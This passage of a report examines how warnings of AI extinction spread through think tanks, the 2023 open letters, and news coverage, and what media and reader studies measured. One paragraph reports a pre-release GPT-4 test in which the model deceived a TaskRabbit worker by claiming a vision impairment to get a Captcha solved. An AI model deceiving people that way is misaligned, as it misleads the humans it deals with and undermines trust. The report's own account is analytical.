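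CSET's funding led to a complaint about conflicts of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, was also a major investor in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in early 2021, around the time Matheny entered government. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The Washington Examiner concedes that such ties do not show that donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often pick people who already agree with them. Even so, a donor who funds one set of views ensures that officials will find people who hold them.

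In London, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther founded the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in 2019. It advises the British government on extreme risks, chiefly from AI and biology, and is funded by charitable donations. In June 2021 the two founders and Toby Ord of Bostrom's institute published proposals for preparing the country for such risks. The national strategy, which promised work on catastrophic risk, came out three months later. The timing is consistent with the proposals having influenced the strategy, but an earlier draft of the strategy or an official's account of writing it would be much better evidence.

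### How the community makes and passes on its ideas

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) studied where the advice came from. Their qualitative study, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, treats effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk as one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They describe four kinds of activity that sustain such a community.

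The first of the four activities is online forums and career advice. Ahmed and her colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and then takes a job at a technology company building language models. They think many real careers have followed a similar path. The second activity is forecasting, which had reached the White House by 2016 through Müller and Bostrom's survey. The third is research papers, which members often post on their own forums, and the fourth is prize competitions, in which donors offer money for work on questions the donors choose.

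Each activity supports the others. A forecast that general AI is near makes safety research seem urgent, the research gives newcomers something to join, and the newcomers later make forecasts and judge prizes. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that this process fuses moral convictions with claims of fact, and that outsiders need to understand this before they rely on either. They also stress the role of money. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund paid for many of the community's organisations and projects, until his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved.

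Most academic fields also have career ladders, prizes and favourite journals. Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately do not examine other communities, including the one concerned with AI's present harms, so they cannot show that the safety community is unusually closed. Learning a belief on a forum also does not make it false. The study is most useful on how the ideas spread. It explains how a government could consult a researcher, a forecaster and a think tank and hear much the same view from each, because they had all learned it in the same places.

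People inside the field have made similar criticisms. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, recalls that until recently most academics considered work on alignment "very fringe". Applicants to the AI Alignment Forum must win the trust of existing members, even if they work in alignment professionally. Transformer, whose main funder is Open Philanthropy under its new name, also quotes a group of researchers who fear that people worried about AI will over-interpret signs of "rogue" behaviour. They compare this to studies of ape language fifty years ago, in which hopeful researchers read too much into what the animals did.

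The usual defence is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Others say peer review in computer science works badly because overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to chatbots. They add that forum posts are free to read and get detailed criticism within days. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, he heard less flattering reasons too. They told him they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write academic papers, and were too busy.

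Policy advice has less reason than laboratory results to skip outside review for the sake of speed. A laboratory result may need to come out before the model it describes goes out of date, but governments rarely move that fast. Britain's white paper, for example, came eighteen months after the strategy that promised it, which left time for several rounds of review.

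## The public letters of 2023 and the surge in news coverage

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people tried it. OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. By mid-2023, an article that OODA Loop republished described public talk about AI as going from "funny sea shanties" to human extinction in six months. Between late March and the end of May, two open letters, a magazine article, a newspaper essay and a resignation each gave journalists a reason to report the warning that AI could end humanity.

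### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, whose January 2015 letter had asked only for research, wrote the first of the new letters. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its staff took advice from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups. The other signatories first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign.

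*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a public letter dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable, and that governments impose it if the companies would not. It also called for dedicated regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

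The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. The closest passages are questions about whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. The same paragraph includes questions about propaganda and lost jobs. Someone who feared widespread, convincing falsehoods could therefore sign alongside someone who expected humanity to end, and a signature alone would not show which concern the signer held.

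More than 1,100 people had signed the open letter by 29 March, when news of it broke, and over 30,000 had by September. They included Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, and engineers from Google and Meta. Press headlines led with Elon Musk. One example is *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is 'Dangerous'* (2023), a news story reposted by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Bengio had advised on the text and helped to invent the methods behind systems like GPT-4, but it was mainly his own institute, Mila, that named him in a headline, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).

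Some of the names on the letter were false. Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Bill Gates appeared at the top of the list before the press embargo lifted. The institute removed them and said it had tightened its checks, but Altman's name reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule's seems to have appeared too. The institute then stopped displaying new signatures while it caught up. It blamed people who had shared the letter early on social media and others who had added names maliciously. It had personally verified the signatures near the top, so the errors do not cast doubt on Bengio's or Musk's, but they make the early totals unreliable.

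Within two days the press was also reporting criticism of the letter. An Agence France-Presse report, published in The Star as *Elon Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics* (2023), opened with the charge that the letter misrepresented an academic paper. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, four researchers objected to the letter, which had cited their work. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, said that the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and that ignoring present harms was a privilege some people did not have. Another of the four, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, had argued that existing AI could worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war.

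Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing researchers meant only that they supported the sentence that cited them, not the whole letter. This does not quite answer Dori-Hacohen, because the sentence was about AI with "human-competitive intelligence" and she had argued that AI could make those dangers worse without reaching human level. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, was also cited and stood by the letter.

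Others accepted the concern but thought a pause would not work. Geoffrey Hinton did not sign because he expected the research would happen in China if it stopped in the United States. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it a collective action problem and guessed that the letter's organisers had meant to start a conversation. Fortune (2023) reported both remarks in June. By then, Musk was saying he had never thought anyone would agree to the pause. Tegmark told the Guardian (2023) much the same in September and blamed a "race to the bottom" among the companies. The institute had said in March that it hoped the letter would help "channel the political will" for regulation.

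### Yudkowsky in TIME and at the White House

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. On the day news of the letter broke, TIME published his alternative, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023). He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his proposal, states would close the big computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

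The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about both texts. According to the official transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), he first asked whether the administration would regulate AI as the letter's signatories wanted. He then told her that an expert was predicting that, without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this "does not sound good". After laughter in the room, Doocy added, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre replied that there was "a comprehensive process in place" and thanked him for the drama.

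Doocy's version left out the condition in Yudkowsky's sentence, which said that everyone would most likely die if someone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current circumstances. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* printed the sentence in full. The Independent reported the exchange to British readers, but it named Yudkowsky's institute just before writing that the White House had seen "the letter from the institute". Readers could easily have concluded that he was behind the letter, which he had declined to sign.

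The claim came up at the White House press briefing, but nothing said there showed that officials relied on it. Jean-Pierre's only concrete answer was to cite the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which addresses harms such as discrimination.

Yudkowsky's article also divided the AI safety community. In a thread about it on the Effective Altruism Forum, one member feared that it would damage the community's credibility with people who took the risk seriously but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. Another wrote that threatening to bomb Chinese data centres was "absolutely insane" for anyone who, like him, put the chance of doom below 20%. Defenders answered that Yudkowsky was only being frank about what it would mean to treat AI like nuclear weapons. One member had shown the article to four friends outside the field, one of whom readily saw the danger but found the article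 overwrought. The founders of the Cambridge centre had planned their press campaign in 2012, but by 2023 too many people were speaking about the risk for anyone to control how it was presented.

### Hogarth's essay and Hinton's resignation

Two weeks later, the investor Ian Hogarth argued in the Financial Times that the race to build advanced AI should slow down. He had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, owned a small stake in Anthropic and had signed the pause letter. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023), he described a London dinner that February at which he asked a researcher how far away artificial general intelligence was. The researcher replied, "It's possible from now onwards," and Hogarth went home thinking of his four-year-old son. He warned that God-like AI, his name for a superintelligent system that learns and develops by itself, could bring about "the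 obsolescence or destruction of the human race".

Hogarth's 2021 survey of the leading AI companies, which few outsiders could have carried out, found fewer than 100 people working on alignment. They made up 2% of staff at DeepMind, about 7% at OpenAI and 42% at Anthropic. He proposed that governments confine attempts to build God-like AI to a single secure site, which he called the Island, and make them illegal everywhere else. He also urged politicians to question company leaders under oath about when they expected to build such AI.

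The person who reposted the essay on LessWrong wrote on 14 April that it had apparently been the most-read story on the newspaper's website a day or two earlier. One reader there objected that the term "God-like" gave critics an easy target. In June the British government put Hogarth in charge of its new AI taskforce.

Hinton, by contrast, spoke for no organisation. On 1 May the New York Times reported that he had left Google, where he had worked for a decade. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported that he corrected the paper the same day. He said he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, not so that he could criticise the company, which he said had "acted very responsibly".

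Hinton told the New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer thought so. Andrew Ng and Rodney Brooks had dismissed the danger in 2014 and 2015 because they considered it remote. Hinton was at least as senior as they were, and he had abandoned the same view of the timing. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, quoted by Fortune (2023), he asked, "How do we survive that?"

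News outlets emphasized different warnings from Hinton in the same week. Lazarus (2023), in the Spectator's *The godfather of AI*, wrote that Hinton now believed AI "could wipe out humanity". The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* put the misuse of AI in its headline and reported his fear that "bad actors" would manipulate elections or instigate violence. DW gave most space to fake images and lost jobs. Hinton had said all of these things, so a reader's idea of what he feared depended on the outlet. On 3 May he told a conference that he now saw AI as a relatively imminent "existential threat", according to MIT Sloan.

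The day after that, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft and two other AI companies. *White House holds news briefing as administration turns attention to AI risks* (Boak, 2023) described the purpose as protecting people's rights and safety. A meeting with four chief executives takes more than three days to arrange, so this one was probably already planned, though its timing suggests a connection to the events just before it.

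### One sentence on 30 May

Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety kept its statement to one sentence, which said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A preamble more than twice as long explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to help, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted.

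CIO Dive counted more than 300 signatories. They included Hinton, Bengio, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Altman, who had testified to the US Senate two weeks earlier. Nobody from Amazon signed, and neither did Meta's leaders. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and so avoided the false signatures that had appeared on the March letter.

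The statement named the risk of extinction, which the pause letter had only hinted at, but made none of that letter's demands. Hinton, who thought a pause unworkable, could therefore sign it, and so could Altman while his company kept training models. The signatures are good evidence that these people were willing to call extinction a serious risk in public, but don't show which laws the signatories would accept. The statement also does not say that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, although the center's own headline described AI as "on Scale" with nuclear war and CIO Dive wrote that the signatories were equating the two.

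The center's headline referred to "Top AI Scientists" and DW's to "Top AI executives". Both were accurate, but it was newer for executives to give such a warning. Altman had written about extinction in 2015, before he helped found OpenAI. Now the heads of three rival companies were jointly warning about what they were building. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work on public campaigns, judged in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that no other effort of this kind had captured as much media attention, but they saw little sign that it had made the public more interested in regulation.

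The 2015 signatories also had no product to point to. Price had explained the danger with gorillas, and Tegmark with a flooded anthill. In 2023 Hogarth and the Future of Life Institute could cite a test that OpenAI ran before releasing GPT-4. Researchers prompted the model to get a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a Captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The researchers had set up the task, so the test is weak evidence of how often the model would deceive people in ordinary use. But anyone who had chatted with ChatGPT could imagine this exchange more easily than the dangers Price and Tegmark had described by analogy.

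The seniority of the people warning about AI also mattered. According to a report carried by the Arizona Daily Star, such warnings were already a "popular pastime" for figures as varied as Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger, but those from insiders attracted particular attention. The insiders disagreed with one another. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, Bengio signed the pause letter, Hinton did not, and Yann LeCun of Meta mocked it.

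### Whether extinction talk serves the companies

Many critics thought the companies stood to gain from the warning, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful enough to buy or invest in. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru, another of Mitchell's co-authors, responded to the pause letter by saying that companies use such "hype" to attract attention and capital. Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* reported a related complaint, that the letter favoured incumbents "inadvertently or otherwise". Large companies can afford expensive audits and licences more easily than start-ups or researchers who give their models away.

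AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates harm from automated decisions, has developed furthest the charge that warnings of extinction serve AI companies. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares these companies with cigarette makers, who responded to scientific evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead talk up future catastrophe, which makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they build. He points out that in 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits, and that in September Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that companies had accepted in the United States.

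Several of Kayser-Bril's details are wrong or weak. He writes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the May statement, but they only signed it. He cites 2016 as a time when US government documents on AI risk did not mention societal collapse, but that year's White House report discussed extinction, if only to set it aside. He also stresses that none of the executives who called for a pause observed one. However, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies with the most work to pause, had not signed the letter calling for it. The criticism applies better to Musk, who announced a rival company, xAI, in July 2023.

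Müller and Spielkamp, in AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, give a more careful explanation of why companies might welcome the warning, one that doesn't assume they invented it. Extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about, they write, because it never threatens the next quarter's results. Profits are safe unless AI gets out of control, and then they no longer matter. The company can fund safety research and look responsible without answering for harm it is causing now.

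People who reject the claim that AI companies invented the fear to sell chatbots usually point out that the worry is older than the companies. Yudkowsky had worked on the problem since 2001, nine years before DeepMind was founded and fourteen years before OpenAI was. Some founders also held the view before they had a product to sell. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, called AI the "number one risk for this century" in 2011, when the company was a year old. This history is strong evidence against the claim, though the companies could still have made use of the fear later.

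A better reply is that many of the people who gave the warning asked for things the companies did not want. The Center for Data Innovation, an industry-backed group whose supporters included Google, publicly opposed the pause, warning that it would give China an advantage. Hogarth wanted to outlaw the kind of work done by a company he part-owned. Hinton quit his job before speaking freely. The industry was also divided. Meta's AI leaders called the fears "ridiculous", and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called debating extinction "an absurd use of our time". Critics can answer that Meta gave its models away, so rules that suited OpenAI would have hurt Meta.

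The critics' theories predict different behaviour. If companies want rules that keep out competitors, they would support licensing and costly safety tests. If they want a distraction, they would sign statements about extinction but resist any binding law and offer voluntary promises instead. A sincerely worried executive might accept a law that slowed every company equally but refuse to slow down alone, which can look like either strategy from outside. Signatures can't distinguish these motives, but lobbying records could, by showing whether a company that warned of extinction in May opposed a specific clause in June that would have cost it money, and what it wanted instead.

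Internal documents would be even stronger evidence. The comparison with tobacco persuades people partly because cigarette companies' internal papers eventually became public and showed what their executives knew. Kayser-Bril cites no such document from an AI company, and he thinks executives more likely noticed the story's appeal and used it than agreed on it in secret. Showing that the distraction worked would also require successive drafts of a law in which protections against present harms disappeared after the letters, and officials on record saying that the risk of extinction was the reason.

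## What studies of news coverage and public opinion measured

The letters of 2023 put extinction into headlines, but memorable headlines are poor evidence of what people usually read about AI. Researchers have since coded tens of thousands of articles, but most of these researchers measured something broader than extinction, such as danger of any kind, so their percentages are easy to misread. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that there are few large studies of how people talk about AI, partly because the subject became prominent only recently.

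### The year before ChatGPT

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) provide the clearest baseline. They collected articles that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022, and kept the 208 that discussed AI in the title or first paragraph. Three trained graduate students coded these on 40 points, including the benefits and costs mentioned and the people quoted. The students agreed closely when they coded the same articles as a check.

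Only a few of the 208 articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. A vaguer category, for unforeseen risks or a "run-away train", covered 9%. Far more articles mentioned the shortcomings of AI (53%) and bias or inequality (25%). Just five mentioned mass unemployment, even though it was a common theme in the 2010s. Journalists rarely used the words "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence", and usually did so to criticise exaggerated claims. One exception was a Washington Post article that raised the possibility that "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern".

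The choice of sources helps explain this. Of the 208 articles, 155 quoted someone from a company and eight quoted an activist. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product under discussion, 71% were mainly positive. Vicsek and colleagues conclude that these papers treated AI as an everyday technology that often disappointed.

But the sample came from a quiet year, after coverage of AI in the three papers had peaked in 2019 and then declined. Nearly half of the sample came from the Wall Street Journal, the paper most favourable to AI. A sample from 2015 to 2017, when Elon Musk's warnings were new, might have contained more about extinction.

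### More danger and far more news

After ChatGPT came out, news about AI multiplied, and a larger share of it concerned danger. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared coverage in the six months before the launch with coverage in the six months after it, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites (eight American, five British and five Indian). The articles run to 31 May 2023, so the later period includes the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the first day of coverage of the extinction statement.

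The researchers used frame semantics, which groups words by the kind of situation they bring to mind. "Warn", for instance, implies a speaker, a listener and a message. Software labelled the frames in every sentence that mentioned AI, and the researchers picked out those connected with danger, including deception, weapons and crime. The share of articles containing at least one such frame rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% afterwards.

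Over the same period, the number of AI articles rose from 132 a month to 842. Combining the two sets of figures gives roughly 50 articles a month with a danger frame before the launch and 380 after it. That is more than a sevenfold increase, but the share of AI articles with a danger frame rose by about a fifth. Most of the growth came from the increase in AI news overall.

Part of the rise in the share of articles with a danger frame may come from the method, because the average article mentioned AI 11.8 times after the launch, up from 8.8, and so had more chances to include one. But danger frames also rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all frames, which extra mentions of AI would not cause by themselves.

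Two coders then read 400 sentences containing danger frames, half from each period. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and two-thirds of the later ones. Specific dangers such as fraud and cheating in exams explain much of the change. Broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, to 28% of the sentences according to one coder and 30.5% according to the other. A warning of extinction would probably fall into this group, but so would a passing reference to "AI risks". Ryazanov and colleagues therefore give good evidence that coverage became more alarmed, but not that the alarm was mainly about the end of humanity.

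Two researchers at the University of Málaga built an "AI anxiety" index for *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), which measures how far a headline presents AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of people. They started with features such as words about the future, question marks, AI as the subject of a verb normally used for people, and scenarios such as a machine uprising. They then combined the nine that worked best together into one score.

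They applied the index to 1,682 headlines from June 2022 to May 2023, taken from one national and one regional paper in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany. After ChatGPT's launch, the index rose by 10.6% overall and by 61.4% in the regional papers. It fell by 6.8% in the national papers (the New York Times, the Guardian, El País, Le Monde and the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung), which ministers and their advisers are more likely to read. By this measure, the national papers' headlines became slightly less anxious over a period that included the pause letter and Hinton's warnings.

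This index is a weak guide to fear of extinction. Its nine features are not very consistent with one another, with a reliability score of 0.587 when researchers usually want at least 0.7. The index also assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether AI is that dangerous. *An Alien in the Newsroom* cites Yuval Noah Harari's warning that AI might destroy civilisation as an example of a mistaken picture of the technology. A reader who agrees with Harari would see a higher score as a sign of better journalism.

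### Why a Spanish study and a 27-country study disagree

Two larger projects put risks to humanity in a separate category and got very different results. In Spain, *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* (García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues, 2026) examined the statements containing the word "risk" in 2,705 texts about AI from six news outlets. Risks to civilisation and humanity were the largest group, at 27.7%. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 27 countries. Existential risk came fifth of its six categories, at 7.24%.

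| | Spanish study | 27-country study |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2022 to November 2023 | January 2022 to October 2024 |
| Language | Spanish | English |
| What it counted | 547 statements containing "risk" that named who or what was in danger | 16,312 articles reporting at least one negative effect of AI |
| How it sorted them | By hand, one category for each statement | With the model GPT-4o, several categories possible for each article |
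| What the category included | Loss of control, pandemics and nuclear war, but also autonomous weapons, disinformation campaigns and espionage | The end of humanity, loss of control and AI acting against human interests |
| Result | 27.7% of statements | 7.24% of articles |

The Spanish category is much broader than the existential category used by Allaham and colleagues. A statement about foreign disinformation could count as a risk to civilisation in the Spanish study, whereas Allaham and colleagues would have put it under societal risks, which appeared in 50.6% of their articles. Their existential category is too narrow in one respect, because they put instructions for building chemical or biological weapons under content safety, although such misuse is one form of the claim that AI could end humanity.

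The ranking also depended on how each team grouped the other harms. The Spanish researchers split them into six groups, including individuals, the economy and institutions, so risks to humanity could come first with just over a quarter of the total. If they had combined individuals and the economy, that group would have come first with 44%.

The search word "risk" also affected which articles qualified. An article quoting the May 2023 statement, which warned of "the risk of extinction", was likely to be included, while one about someone losing a job to a chatbot might never use the word.

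The gap is much smaller when both results are expressed as shares of all the AI articles collected. The 152 Spanish statements about humanity would account for 5.6% of the 2,705 texts if each came from a different text, and less if some shared one. In the 27-country study, 7.24% of 16,312 is about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of the 42,853 collected. The Spanish share is then at most about twice the 27-country share, instead of almost four times as large.

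Timing may explain the rest of the difference. The Spanish study covers only the year of the public letters, while the 27-country study begins almost a year before ChatGPT and continues well after the first excitement. In Spain, mentions of risks to humanity reached 25 in April 2023, 31 in May and 42 in November, the month of Britain's AI summit. García-Orosa and colleagues link the May peak to the extinction statement, but the Center for AI Safety published it on 30 May, so it could affect only the last two days of that month's count. Hinton's resignation on 1 May more likely caused most of the rise.

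Neither figure is exact. The Spanish team's published counts contain an obvious error, listing 282 uses of "risk" in connection with AI at El Confidencial but only 111 uses in total. Allaham and his co-authors could download only about a quarter of the articles they had identified, mainly because of paywalls and dead links. GPT-4o also classified some kinds of harm poorly, so they reported only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases human coders had found.

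One of those co-authors, Nicholas Diakopoulos, had criticised the early coverage of chatbots. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quotes him calling it "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI". His team's later count suggests that extinction was a small part of the overall coverage. The criticism and the count are compatible if the early months were unusual, or if a few dramatic stories made more impression than many ordinary ones.

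### Differences between countries and parties

In the 27-country study, European outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.0% of articles on AI's negative effects, compared with 6.7% for North American outlets. The study's European outlets all publish in English, so the figure is weak evidence of what most people in France or Germany read. The regional order is different for caution in general. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), which labelled 12,924 articles from 12 outlets by the moral of each story, identifies a cautionary bias in North American news. A story can urge caution about privacy or jobs without mentioning extinction.

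An outlet's political leaning made a similar difference. Across all regions, right-leaning outlets raised existential risk in 9.1% of these articles and left-leaning ones in 6.8%. The gap is small, but it is evidence against the idea that the warning appealed mainly to the left.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a second paper by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, sorted 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa into seven categories of risk. The category "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which covered both existential risk and ordinary faults, appeared in 20.0% of American articles. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 37.3%, and malicious use in 31.1%.

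Within that safety category, left-leaning American outlets wrote about weaknesses such as guardrails that users could easily break, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI that might cause mass harm or "annihilate" humankind. The 20.0% is therefore not a measure of existential coverage, because it also includes articles about badly behaved chatbots. The paper also uses the same news database and covers the same period as the 27-country study, so it is not independent confirmation.

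AI has since become a routine news subject. Simon, in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, found AI in about 10% of all stories from more than 1,600 English-language outlets between January 2025 and June 2026, and climate change in about 2%. If 2.8% of those AI stories raised existential risk, as in the earlier 27-country sample, that would be about one in 360 of all stories. But Simon did not count existential risk separately, and its share of AI coverage could have risen or fallen since the earlier sample. His figures also end before September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher's resignation set off a new surge of attention.

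### Who made the argument

The most detailed evidence of who warned about AI's long-term risks comes from Sweden. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 pieces that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three of the researchers divided these among themselves and decided whether each piece's main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or neither. Long-term risk meant hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence.

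Of the 74 pieces, 11 were about long-term risk. Academics wrote eight of those, someone in industry wrote one, and academics and people in industry co-wrote two. Politicians wrote 14 pieces and non-governmental organisations wrote 10, but none of these was about long-term risk. Most of the politicians' pieces did not argue about risk.

Computer scientists were the largest group of academic authors, but they did not write about long-term risk either. The academics who did came from mathematics, economics, philosophy, neuroscience, physics and data science. One mathematician wrote four of the pieces. The Swedish warnings therefore came from a few people, as the earliest British ones had.

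Bruinsma and colleagues studied opinion pieces, which people choose to write, so a politician's silence there is not evidence of what that politician thought or said in parliament. The sample is also small, at 74 pieces, and the researchers do not report checking whether two people would code the same piece the same way. One researcher, Moa Johansson, had co-written two of the pieces, including one whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". The team disclosed this and had someone else code both.

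Politicians were much more visible in the Spanish news reports, where journalists quote people on subjects they might not write about themselves. Government and regulators accounted for 25.6% of the voices on AI risk of any kind, companies for 21.5%, academics and other experts for 15.9%, and non-governmental organisations for 3.8%. Company voices were most frequent in May 2023, when the heads of the leading AI companies signed the extinction statement.

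In 30 years of American and British news coverage, the ten most-quoted AI scholars received 70% of the space given to AI scholars, according to an earlier study that Ryazanov and colleagues cite. When coverage relies on so few experts, one famous person's change of mind can alter it quickly, as Hinton's did.

### The charge of distraction

Even occasional stories about extinction could do harm if they drew attention away from problems that AI already causes. Nature made this criticism in a June 2023 editorial, which told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, also quotes its statement that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

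AI researchers have made the same case. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues warn that a focus on extinction may keep people from dealing with the harm AI does to society now. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, so the warning also comes from within the industry.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called fears of an AI apocalypse exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The Lords still thought that a catastrophe, though less likely, could not be ruled out.

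The argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's other dangers assumes that attention is limited. A minister who spends time on superintelligence, for example, has less time for facial recognition. But someone who starts worrying about AI after reading an article on extinction may then read about its other dangers.

Critics say, for example, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues break this argument into three claims that people can check: investment rose, talk of extinction caused the rise, and the extra money drew effort away from present harms. They doubt the second claim because ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have attracted investors and frightened people at the same time. They also doubt that companies neglect present harms, because such harms can damage a brand and recent corporate communications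 show strong concern about them.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied coverage of AI in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, which summarises their findings, all three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change and presented its arrival as inevitable, even when they were unsure where it would lead. Magalhães argues that this served the interests of large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who call for resistance. The pause letter and Yudkowsky's article complicate this argument, because both combined extreme fears with a demand to stop.

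In a news report that the Spanish researchers quote, the campaigner Max Tegmark said that fighting between people who care about fairness and people who fear extinction helps AI companies avoid regulation.

The newspaper counts give some evidence on whether stories about risks to humanity crowd out stories about present harms. In Spain, mentions of risks to individuals, such as lost privacy, rose from 9 in March 2023 to 24 in April, when mentions of risks to humanity were also high. In May, mentions of risks to humanity rose further, while mentions of risks to individuals fell to 17. In Sweden, pieces on short-term risk increased more after ChatGPT's release than pieces on long-term risk did. These counts do not suggest large-scale crowding out, but they cannot show how much journalists would have written about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

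### Testing the charge on readers

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total between February and June 2024. The participants were 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

The researchers assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with opening lines about threats to humanity's existence, another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and the fourth read no headlines. The headlines came from real articles, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. If extinction stories distract people from present harms,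 those who read them should rate those harms lower than the group that read no headlines.

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12-point increase could be due to chance.

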